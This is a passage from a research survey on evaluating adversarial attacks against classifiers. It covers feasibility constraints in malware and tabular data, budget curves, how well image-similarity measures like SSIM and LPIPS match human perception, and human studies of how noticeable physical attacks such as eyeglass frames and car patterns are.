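Counting changed features is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the malware detector DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They started from malicious apps that each detector had caught, 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Excluding apps on which the code-analysis software crashed, both detectors accepted every altered app that the attack produced. The attack had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but one added piece of code can change several at once. Editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. The team concludes that measuring effort by the size of the feature change overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

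### Records with fixed and dependent fields

With tabular data, such as credit applications or summaries of network traffic, an evaluator may have only the table and no underlying object to test. Rules about the fields then define the feasible set. The attacker cannot alter some fields, and others depend on one another. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from botnet detection, where the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. A record with 10 connections of 500 bytes each must have a total of 5,000 bytes. If an attack lowers the total to 4,000 and leaves the other two fields unchanged, no real traffic could have produced the record.

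Dyrmishi and colleagues checked examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient without accounting for such rules. None of the PGD examples satisfied the rules for botnet traffic or Windows malware. All the malware examples from MoEvA2, an attack that does account for the rules, satisfied them. Even then, there may be no working file with those features, because the rules cover only part of what a file needs.

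Unrealistic attacks remain popular partly because they are fast. PGD took 0.002 seconds to make a malware example. AIMED, which edits real malware files and runs them in isolation to check that they still work, took 45 seconds.

The team then tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects a classifier against realistic attacks. For film reviews, the unrealistic attack replaces letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic attacks replace words with synonyms. The table gives each classifier's accuracy under a realistic attack.

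| Classifier | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The malware and botnet rows use PGD for the unrealistic examples. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table for botnet traffic.)

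In this experiment, training on unrealistic examples was as useful as training on realistic ones for botnet traffic, but almost useless for malware. Using four times as many unrealistic malware examples made no noticeable difference. It therefore seems unlikely that a single correction factor could turn a PGD success rate into a realistic one, though the experiment measured the effect of training and not the gap between those rates. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference between the two datasets partly by the direction of the changes. On botnet data, the two attacks moved the features in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. On malware, the average was 0.39.

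The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The realistic botnet attack also edits features, although it obeys the rules, so it resembles PGD more than an attack on real traffic might. The malware detector was a random forest, a vote among decision trees, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the team computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network. That can't fully explain why those examples didn't help, because examples from MoEvA2, which needs no gradient, didn't help either.

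*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, points to a lack of standardised benchmarks for evaluating tabular classifiers. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) cites the criticism that much work on network security borrows its assumptions about attackers from computer vision, although network data must obey strict rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool designed to keep the changed records valid and realistic. It also adjusts the measured distance between records to account for the quality of the adversarial examples.

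### Turning one success rate into a curve

Whether an attacker can make a change is often a matter of degree. Larger frames are harder to pass off as ordinary glasses, and some edits take weeks. An evaluator can account for this by giving each change a difficulty score and measuring V separately for each budget B, where the feasible set includes only changes that score B or less. The resulting curve, V(B), never falls as the budget grows.

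An evaluation should measure attacks by whatever limits the attacker. For eyeglasses, money is hardly a limit, since Sharif could print a pair of frames for about $0.22, and the area the frames cover matters more. For one of three wearers, frames covering about 6% of the image never fooled one of the networks, while frames covering 10% fooled it in 80% of photographs. This is only one person and two frame sizes, but an evaluator who tested only the smaller frames would have called this network safe from him. Which of two classifiers is harder to evade can also depend on frame size. If attackers succeed against classifier A in 20% of attempts with small frames and 80% with large ones, and against B in 35% and 50%, then A is the better choice only if attackers couldn't wear the large frames without being noticed.

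In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed such a curve for detectors of phishing websites. Their data set describes 11,055 websites by 30 features, each valued −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). The attacker may only raise values, which corresponds to removing signs of phishing. Each one-step increase has a cost that reflects how long the change takes. The cost is 1 for surface features, such as the form of a link, which take up to a day to change; 3 for features such as the length of the domain's registration; and 4 for infrastructure features, such as the age of the domain, which take several weeks.

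For each phishing site that a detector had caught, the team found the minimal evasion cost (MEC), the lowest total cost at which the detector accepts the site. The survival rate is then

S(B) = Pr(MEC > B),

the share of caught sites that an attacker with budget B cannot get past the detector. The search was exact up to a budget of 18, so within the stated rules it missed no cheaper attack. With all 30 features, about 31% of sites could evade detection at a cost of 1, which puts S(1) at 69%. The median cost was 2 for all four types of classifier, although their ordinary accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. Between 82% and 96% of the edits fell on just three features. To turn S(B) into V(B), an evaluator would also have to count the 5% to 10% of phishing sites that the detectors missed with no attack at all.

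The median covers only sites that could evade detection, so it may not change when more sites fail to. In a stricter version of the test, the attacker could not make infrastructure features look fully legitimate. For some detectors that relied mainly on such features, 17% to 19% of sites then had no successful attack within the budget, but the median stayed the same. The survival curve includes these sites.

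Allagan and colleagues argue that cheap features limit how robust any classifier can be. If a share α of caught sites can evade detection through one change at the lowest price, then at least that share has a minimal cost no higher than that price. This is true, but it nearly restates its premise. Whether one cheap change is enough depends on the classifier as well as on the prices, and a classifier that ignored the cheap features would avoid the limit, though it would probably be less accurate. The agreement between four quite different classifiers is better evidence for their claim.

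The researchers estimated the effort each change takes themselves, and they tested the attacks on records in a data set, not on live websites. Doubling every estimate would double the median, so the median of 2 means little without the list of estimates. Their conclusions depend more on the order of the estimates, which is easier to defend because acquiring an old domain plainly takes longer than editing a page. The rule that values may only rise leaves out some changes a real attacker could make. Allowing those changes could only reduce the effort needed, so the rule tends to make the detectors look more robust than they are.

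A curve should vary the attacker's budget and hold the evaluator's computing budget fixed. If an evaluator uses more computing time at the larger attack budgets, part of the rise in V(B) may come from the better search. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests that varied both budgets. Raising the limit on the size of the change drastically reduced robust accuracy. Extra steps of a gradient attack made little difference on ordinary neural networks but mattered more for foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance for use on many tables. Extra steps of a search that needs no gradient mattered mainly on one data set of web addresses and for classifiers built from decision trees.

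## Testing image-similarity measures against human judgement

A search can try thousands of changes to one image, too many for people to judge individually. For the noticing test N, evaluators therefore usually compute each changed image's distance from the original and pass any change below a threshold. This test is reliable only to the extent that the computed distance matches the difference people see.

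### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Sharif and colleagues distinguish two properties that a condition of the form D(x, x′) ≤ ε can have:

necessary: if x′ looks like x, then D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

sufficient: if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, then x′ looks like x.

A perfect noticing test would use a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a change to go unnoticed. If the condition isn't necessary, the test rejects some changes that nobody would notice, and V comes out too low. If it isn't sufficient, the test accepts some changes that people would notice, and V comes out too high. An insufficient condition can also harm a defence, because engineers who train a network to give every image within ε of the original the same label may teach it to keep that label for images in which people see something else.

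Small rotations and shifts show that two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm. Sharif and colleagues measured two examples from earlier work, thumbnails of a dog and a horse that researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. The pictures still looked much the same, but a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. Each thumbnail has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. In each picture, at least 3,010 of these values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43. The largest single change was at least 0.87, whereas the usual L∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. The distances are large because a slight rotation moves every edge, and a pixel on the dark side of an edge may end up on the light side.

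### The labelling study of 2018

Showing that closeness isn't sufficient either requires images that are within the limit but look different to people. Sharif and colleagues looked for such images in three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with a total of 399 participants from the United States. They doubted that people could usefully rate similarity directly, because two images can be alike in many ways. Instead, each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

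Each study showed three separate groups of people different versions of the same images. One group saw the unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples, computed to fool a network but not people. The third saw versions that the researchers had designed to mislead both the network and people, at a similar distance from the originals. If separate groups label two versions of an image differently, the versions definitely look different. If the groups agree, the versions probably look similar, though this is weaker evidence.

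The L0 study used handwritten digits. The ordinary attack changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. To make the misleading versions, a team member edited the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output, and changed 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. The other two studies used thumbnails of animals and vehicles, and a program made both kinds of altered image. The table gives the share of correct labels.

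| Norm | Distance from the original | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Deliberately misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4% to 5% of pixels, on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. A majority vote would have mislabelled every hand-edited digit. Participants evidently saw a different digit, because they were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 out of 5, against 4.47 for unaltered digits). In the L2 and L∞ studies, confidence in the misleading images fell to about 3, so many of those images were probably just hard to make out.

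The researchers stress that these counterexamples don't show that published attacks produce such images. The studies also cover only two networks and two sets of very small pictures. A tighter threshold might be sufficient, although it might also rule out attacks that work. The possibility that a tighter threshold is sufficient matters most for L∞, because a limit of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual eight, and even the ordinary attack lowered people's accuracy at that limit. So the L∞ study doesn't settle whether 8/255 is sufficient.

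The other limit that Sharif and colleagues acknowledge matters more for practicable attacks. People can agree on an image's label and still notice that something has been changed. Everyone would label a stop sign covered in stickers as a stop sign, but they would also see the stickers. The labelling task checks whether a change has preserved the true label, which is what Borji's wider definition requires. Sharif and colleagues say that for disguises at an airport, one would want to know whether an observer can reliably tell adversarial images from ordinary ones.

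### The point at which people notice a change

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) object to the labelling study because people notice a small change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would give the photograph a new label. They instead measure the just-noticeable difference, the point at which a viewer first sees that something has changed. Their survey of 32 papers gave them reason to think the matter was neglected, since 27 used pixel norms in attacks and about half of those did so because other papers had.

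Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different, and could go back to the original at any time. Of the ten kinds of change, two came from standard attacks and eight were artificial, such as altering a square in the middle or scattered single pixels. The team enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

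The artificial changes make it possible to test every Lp norm at once. Suppose a change alters s of the image's colour values by a steps each. Its norm is then

‖x − x′‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p).

If two changes alter the same number of values (s), their Lp norms are equal only when they also alter each value by the same amount (a), whatever p is. So if any Lp norm matched perception, people would notice both changes at the same a, but they didn't. On the cat, the median viewer noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 steps when the values were scattered over the picture, but at 37 steps when they lay around the eyes. On the panda, the median viewer noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 steps, but a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels (again 288 values) at 31 steps. How noticeable a change is depends on where it lies and which colours it affects, and no Lp norm accounts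 for either.

The same data fill the gap that the labelling study left at 8/255. When the change covered a square of 101 × 101 pixels on the panda, the median viewer noticed it at six steps, which is inside the usual limit. The scattered red values went unnoticed up to about seven times the limit. On this one photograph, then, the 8/255 condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the median viewer. (These artificial changes were not designed to fool a classifier.)

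Sen and colleagues also tested which measure comes closest to human judgement. A perfect measure would give the same value to every just-noticeable change to a given photograph, so they looked for the one whose values varied least. The L3 norm did best, ahead of L1, L2, L∞ and several more elaborate measures, though its values still varied a good deal. To compare measures with different units, the team divided each measure's values by its value for the original photograph against a black image. A different scaling might have favoured another measure, and the test used only three photographs.

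### How SSIM and LPIPS work

SSIM and LPIPS are the best-known attempts to match human judgement of image similarity better than a norm does. Both are full-reference measures, meaning they compare the changed image with the original.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For a window with contents x in one image and y in the other, it multiplies three terms:

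SSIM(x, y) = [ (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) ] · [ (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ] · [ (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃) ].

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, and σ is the standard deviation of that brightness, which measures contrast. The covariance of the two windows, σₓᵧ, measures whether they are light and dark in the same places. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average of the window scores, and identical images score 1.

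Two changes to an image can have the same L2 and L∞ norms but very different SSIM scores. In a window of two pixels with brightness 0.45 and 0.55, brightening both by 0.1 gives 0.55 and 0.65. Brightening the first and darkening the second by 0.1 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which reverses the pattern. Both changes have an L2 norm of 0.14 and an L∞ norm of 0.1, but SSIM, calculated without its stabilising constants, is 0.98 for the first and −1 for the second. Sharif and colleagues used this difference to make their L2 and L∞ images. They kept the norm fixed while raising SSIM for the ordinary adversarial examples and lowering it for the misleading ones.

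Like the norms, SSIM can still rate different images as similar and similar images as different. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between the first picture and a copy of it with random noise added. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face swapped in, while the slightly rotated horse scored 0.36 against its original. No threshold can correct both faults, since one low enough to accept the rotated horse would also accept the picture of a different animal.

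LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the two images after a neural network has processed them. Both images go through a network trained to classify photographs. At several of its layers, the network produces a list of numbers for each position in the image, which describes the patterns around that position. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, takes the difference between the two images' lists, multiplies it by a set of weights, and squares its length. It averages the results over positions and adds up the layers:

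LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y′ₗ) ‖² ].

The y's are the scaled lists for the two images, w holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The designers showed people a patch of an image with two distorted versions, asked which version was closer to the original, and fitted the weights to the answers. Identical images score 0.

A distance based on a network's internal features can be a poor measure of how noticeable an adversarial change is. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler measure of this kind than LPIPS, the distance between the last internal features of the Inception V3 classifier. For changes to the macaw that viewers found just noticeable, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for a standard attack. This is probably because the team had computed the attack against the same network, so it changed those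 features far more than it changed the picture's appearance. The figures don't apply directly to LPIPS, which uses other layers and weights fitted to people's answers, but they suggest that an evaluator shouldn't compute LPIPS with the network under attack.

### Why L2 does well in one study and badly in another

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to contradict the finding that no norm matches human judgement. The researchers applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 adversarial images. Under controlled laboratory lighting, 18 people compared each image with its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The researchers then computed how well 15 full-reference measures and three norms agreed with the average ratings.

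They conclude that the norms are unsuitable, and that L2 is acceptable but worse than the other measures. Their own table doesn't bear out the remark about L2. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.958, higher than SSIM's 0.939, and only one of the 15 measures beat it, a measure called MAD with 0.973. L2 tied with PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, as it had to. PSNR is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE ),

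where MSE is the average squared difference per value, which is the square of L2 divided by the number of values. For images of one size, PSNR therefore puts them in exactly the same order as L2, only reversed. The table does support the criticism of L∞, which had a rank correlation of only 0.645.

L2 can do this well and still fail the test by Sen and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. Fezza and colleagues used six similar attacks, all of which follow the network's gradient, and varied their strength from invisible to severe. Almost any measure of size will rate heavy noise as larger than faint noise. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and varied the kind of change.

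A larger study fits this explanation. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) implemented 20 attacks in 23 settings and computed 24 measures on six sets of images. Half of the attacks were evasion attacks. The rest were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the network beforehand so that a trigger, such as a small patch, produces the wrong label. The team collected 1,526 questionnaires, mainly from computer science students. Some participants saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. Others saw the altered image after three clean images from the same collection, or with no clean images, and said whether it looked suspicious.

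The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between each measure and the share of viewers who detected an attack. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the attacks in the same order as people do.

| Measure | Original alongside | Other clean images first | No clean images | Noise attacks only, other clean images first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
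| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When viewers see the original alongside, L2 does as well as SSIM and LPIPS. All the measures do worse when viewers have no original to compare, though LPIPS loses the least. The last column leaves out patches and changes to the whole picture, such as colour filters and warping, and keeps attacks that add faint noise everywhere. Most of the measures then recover, but L∞ doesn't, probably because many of the noise attacks used the same limit of eight steps and so differ little in L∞.

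An attack that applied an Instagram colour filter had the largest mean squared error, and viewers spotted the change 98.6% of the time when they could see the original. Without the original, only 33% to 39% found the picture suspicious. A filtered photograph looks like many other photographs, so the change is perceptible but inconspicuous. A full-reference measure can't capture this because it always compares the picture with the original, whereas a guard looking at someone in patterned glasses has no picture of the same scene without the glasses.

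Viewers also often noticed noise within the usual limit. On average, they detected the noise-based evasion attacks 62.0% of the time when the original was shown alongside, and 49.4% of the time after seeing other clean images. Liu and colleagues conclude that a limit of eight steps is too loose to keep noise unnoticed. Noise was easier to see on plain backgrounds than in busy photographs, but the 24 measures gave much the same results on all six sets of images.

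Detection rates should be read alongside false alarms, because people also flag clean images. Overall detection was 75.9% when viewers had the original, 62.2% when they had other clean images and 67.9% when they had none, while false alarms rose from 5.2% to 12.5% and then 23.7%. Liu and colleagues take the rise in detection from 62.2% to 67.9% as evidence against the claim that attacks easily escape viewers who don't know the images. But the gap between detections and false alarms shrank from 71 percentage points to 50 and then 44. Viewers with no clean images for comparison seem to have become more suspicious of every image, and no better at telling attacked images from clean ones.

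### Attacks on the measure itself

An attacker can fool a similarity measure in much the same way as a classifier. SSIM and LPIPS are smooth functions of the pixels, so an attack can follow the gradient of either measure along with the classifier's. In the L∞ study by Sharif and colleagues, people's accuracy was 79% when the attack raised SSIM after every step and 36% when it lowered SSIM, at the same L∞ limit. Although SSIM tracked people's judgement in that study, the two disagree in other cases, such as the two animals, and an attack that only has to keep SSIM high can exploit such cases.

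*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites direct attacks on LPIPS. LPIPS is especially exposed because it uses the kind of neural network that evasion attacks fool. The paper also cites R-LPIPS, a variant that takes adversarial changes into account.

This problem can arise even when nobody is trying to deceive the evaluator. If a change counts as unnoticeable when its SSIM score passes a threshold, a strong search will tend to find changes that are more noticeable than their scores suggest, since these allow the most damage for a given score. A measure that agrees well with people on ordinary distortions can therefore do worse on the images that a search selects. A score that multiplies attack success by similarity has the same weakness.

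### Reporting several measures at once

Some researchers now report several measures. Dai and colleagues study attacks computed on one network and used on others, and report nine measures for each attack, using 1,000 images. Six are full-reference measures: PSNR, LPIPS, MS-SSIM (which applies SSIM at several scales), DISTS, TOPIQ-FR and LF, which compares the coarse content of the two images. NIQE and CLIP-IQA judge the changed image alone. FID compares the whole set of changed images with the whole set of originals. The table shows three of the seven attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16/255. The success rate is an average over eight networks, including the one used to compute the attack.

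| Measure | Better if | PGD | MDCSMI | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | higher | 28.61 | 25.57 | 26.18 |
| MS-SSIM | higher | 0.953 | 0.903 | 0.879 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.155 | 0.343 | 0.293 |
| DISTS | lower | 0.172 | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| TOPIQ-FR | higher | 0.741 | 0.547 | 0.440 |
| LF | lower | 0.0164 | 0.0266 | 0.0337 |
| NIQE | lower | 8.29 | 23.74 | 6.75 |
| CLIP-IQA | higher | 0.552 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
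| FID | lower | 40.89 | 73.25 | 143.21 |
| Attack success rate | | 31.98% | 46.66% | 96.10% |

PGD scores better than OPS on eight of the nine measures and worse on NIQE. The measures are split five to four between MDCSMI and OPS, and even PSNR and MS-SSIM, which both compare an image with its original, rank the two attacks in opposite orders. OPS would appear less visible than MDCSMI in a paper that reported only LPIPS, and more visible in one that reported only MS-SSIM.

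The attacks also differ in success rate, and PGD may look cleaner only because it is a weak attack. Dai and colleagues therefore vary the limit to compare attacks at equal success rates. Stronger attacks need a much smaller limit to reach PGD's 32%, and at that success rate they score better than PGD on the measures reported. This comparison is fairer but still relies on the same measures.

Using a panel of measures protects readers against a researcher who picks the one favourable measure, and disagreement within the panel is a useful warning. But the measures are not independent. Liu and colleagues found that most of the measures they tried had a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value with mean squared error, PSNR or SSIM, so when eight measures agree and one disagrees, the eight may provide much less evidence than eight independent measures would.

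The two properties from the start of this section, necessity and sufficiency, also matter when a panel of measures is turned into a noticing test. If a change must pass every measure, the slightly rotated horse fails because it fails the L∞ condition, however well it does on the others. If passing one measure is enough, the hand-edited digits pass because they pass on L0, though people read them as other digits. Sharif and colleagues point out that, in general, joining conditions with "and" can't make an unnecessary condition necessary, and joining them with "or" can't make an insufficient one sufficient. Using "and" can still make a test more nearly sufficient, but the test then rejects more changes that nobody would notice. Using "or" has the opposite effects. An evaluator could report V under both rules to show how much it depends on the choice, but the true value may not lie between the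 two results.

An attack can also be tuned to score well on a panel of measures. Dai and colleagues add a penalty that discourages an attack from pushing many pixel values to the limit, and report that LPIPS improves by 17% on average over the seven attacks. The largest change to any pixel value usually stays at 16/255, so the L∞ norm doesn't reflect the improvement. But they chose the penalty's strength separately for each attack to get the best values of the measures, using the same 1,000 images on which they report results, so the gains may be smaller on new images. They also ran no study with people, which they name as a limitation.

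A computed measure is most defensible when it is used for a single kind of change, with a threshold based on people's answers about that kind. Liu and colleagues think some measures could replace a user study for noise spread over the whole image. They found only weak correlations within the other categories, including patches, which are closer to what an attacker can print.

Another option is to have people judge similarity during the search. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) uses a search that needs no distance measure. The search generates a batch of changed images, a person picks the ones closest to the original, and the search builds the next batch from those. To check that people agree with one another, the team first had twenty participants each pick the five closest images out of up to 20, for each of ten originals. On average, a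 participant differed from the group in 0.73 of the five picks, while a ranking by the L1 norm, the sum of all the pixel changes, did slightly worse, differing in 1.18. Three rounds of picking were enough when the search could change only the overall colour balance, but changing individual pixels took 100 to 180 rounds for a single image.

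## Asking people whether they would notice

For an object in plain view, such as a pair of patterned glasses, the noticing test must measure whether people who see it become suspicious. The most direct way is to show people the object and record their reactions, but few researchers have done so. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed that their attack looked natural or stealthy. Of those, eleven reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people, using very different methods.

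### Four tasks and the threats they fit

| Task | What participants do | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rating naturalness | Score each object, often from 1 to 5 | An object that stays in public, where someone may complain about it or remove it |
| Telling attacked from ordinary objects | Label each object, knowing that some are attacks or fakes | An attacker who has to pass a guard on the lookout for attacks |
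| Noticing during another task | Drive, shop or check names, and answer questions afterwards | An attacker who passes drivers, clerks or passers-by with other things to do |
| Reporting what looks wrong | Say in their own words what, if anything, seems odd | An attacker who has to pass an inspector with time to look but no particular attack in mind |

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. A driver who would never remark on a sticker may still give it 2 out of 5 for naturalness when asked. People who know that some objects are attacks look harder than people who don't, so using them to stand in for busy drivers would make V too low. No particular naturalness score marks the point where an odd object becomes a suspicious one. Free reports help with interpretation because they show what people noticed. For example, someone who remarks on the shape of the glasses hasn't noticed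 an attack that lies in the pattern.

*IAP* (2025), a paper on patches meant to be invisible, reports a test in which 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples, viewed pairs of clean and attacked images. They spotted the new patch 4.2% of the time and an older kind 94.5% of the time. Ordinary observers would hardly do better, so the new patch is probably hard to see, at least on a screen.

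Two studies of driving came closer to measuring suspicion. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tested a traffic cone reshaped so that a car's sensors would miss it. The study showed drivers road scenes containing an ordinary cone, the attack cone or one of two harmless broken cones, and asked whether each was a valid cone and which had the strangest shape. Drivers generally found the attack cone no more suspicious than the ordinary one, and less suspicious than some broken ones. The broken cones are a useful comparison because damaged objects are common on roads and people rarely take them for attacks.

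The other study, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), asked participants with driving experience to imagine driving a car with automated assistance. Of these participants, 80% said they would take over on seeing a physical patch from earlier work. Safety depends on whether drivers act, but they also take over for harmless debris, so an evaluator would also need the takeover rate for an ordinary oddity.

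### The eyeglass study

Sharif and colleagues ran an online study of the eyeglass frames their generator network produces. They recruited 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, and told them the team was developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real and 15 attack frames in random order and labelled each one as real or algorithmically generated. The frames differed only in their colouring.

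The pictures were flat and not photo-realistic, so participants often doubted even the real designs. The researchers therefore counted attack frames as inconspicuous if participants called them real about as often as real frames, with no statistically significant difference.

| Frames | Labelled real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| New method, all frames | 47% |
| New method, for attacks on image files | 49% |
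| New method, for physical attacks | 45% |
| Earlier attack, on image files | 31% |
| Earlier attack on image files, with a limit on the largest pixel change | 30% |
| Earlier attack, physical | 34% |

By this criterion, the new frames as a group did not count as inconspicuous, because the gap between 61% and 47% was significant. They were still a clear improvement on the earlier attack. Limiting the largest pixel change didn't help. Harder attacks looked less real. Patterns that let one person avoid recognition passed as real 52% of the time, compared with 38% for patterns meant to work for many wearers.

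The average probably understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker needs only one good pair. The best 26% of the new frames for image files and the best 14% of the physical ones looked as real to participants as the better half of the real designs. These shares may be slightly too high. The researchers used the same answers to pick the best frames and to score them, so some frames probably ranked high by luck.

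A pattern also has to fool the classifier. For their physical tests, Sharif and colleagues sampled 48 patterns from each generator and kept the one that fooled the network best, without considering appearance. An evaluator estimating V would do better to have people screen all 48 first, then choose the most effective pattern that passes.

The participants' task also differs from a guard's. They judged whether a computer had designed the frames, and someone can believe that without suspecting an attack. They did not see the frames on a face.

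### Sensitivity, false alarms and rare attacks

How often people flag an attack depends both on how well they can tell it from an ordinary object and on how readily they flag anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each object gives an observer some impression of oddness, which varies from case to case, and the observer flags the object when the impression passes a personal threshold. If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the averages for attacked and clean objects, in standard deviations, is

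d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the hit rate, the share of attacked objects that people flag, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean objects that they flag. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When people can't tell attacked objects from clean ones, H equals F and d′ is 0.

Suppose people flag 30% of attacked objects and 10% of clean ones. Then

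d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76.

A warning might make the same people flag 50% of attacked objects and 22% of clean ones. Their hit rate would be 20 points higher, but d′ would still be about 0.76, so the warning would have made them more willing to flag objects without improving their ability to tell attacked ones from clean ones.

In the eyeglass study, labelling a frame as generated counts as a flag. Participants flagged 69% of the earlier attack's frames for image files and 39% of the real designs, which gives a d′ of about 0.78. This d′ is nearly the same as in the invented example, although the hit rate here is more than twice as high. For all the new frames together, d′ is about 0.36. Both figures are rough because they use one false-alarm rate for all participants. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, d′ was about 1.2 for viewers who had no clean images for comparison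 and 1.5 for those who had some.

Real attacks are also rare. Suppose one object in 1,000 is attacked, and a guard who flags 30% of attacked objects and 10% of clean ones sees 100,000 objects. The guard flags 30 of the 100 attacked objects and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 0.3% of the 10,020 flagged objects have been attacked.

The hit rate of 30% means that an attack gets past a single observer 70% of the time. If five observers judged independently, at least one would flag it 83% of the time, but at least one would also flag 41% of clean objects. The false-alarm rate shows how many needless checks would come from relying on people, and d′ allows comparisons between studies whose participants differed in how suspicious they were. The 0.3% indicates whether anyone is likely to act on a flag. A guard who can check a pair of glasses in ten seconds might accept 334 checks for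 each attack found, but a road authority wouldn't close a lane when so few flags are correct.

The rarity of attacks probably changes the hit rate too, because guards who learn that almost every flag is false have reason to flag less. Participants in the eyeglass study had no such reason, since half the frames were attacks.

### What people found natural on cars

The largest set of ratings for physical attacks is the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset by Li and colleagues. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to produce 2,688 pictures of a car in seven versions. One was clean, one had harmless pictures painted on it, and five carried published attacks. Each version appears against two backgrounds, in two kinds of light, from 32 angles and at three distances.

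The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their gaze, then rated how natural it looked from 1 to 5. The clean car averaged 3.93. The highest-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, and the other four ranged from 2.13 to 2.48.

The harmless painted car scored 2.85, barely more than MeshAdv. The best attack looks almost normal next to a decorated car, though no attack looks natural next to a clean one. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, participants were asked to consider whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", so a garish car can score badly without making anyone suspect an attack. The decorated car seems the better comparison for a noticing test wherever such cars are common.

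Light, angle and distance significantly affected how natural the cars looked to people, but whether the setting was a crossroads or a car park did not. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and changing the conditions alone could raise a rating by up to 35%. The picture used to disguise an attack had a smaller effect, as replacing a bird, a Pikachu or a smile with a cat raised ratings by 5% to 8%.

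The ranking of attacks by naturalness also depended on the viewing conditions. An attack called UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at ten metres and from some angles. Researchers could therefore make either attack look better by choosing which photographs to show. To prevent this, Li and colleagues propose a standard set of ten views per attack, chosen because they affect the ranking. They also found that conditions that made an attack look more natural generally made it less effective, but some made it more effective. Evaluators should therefore use the same conditions to measure how noticeable an attack is and how often it succeeds.

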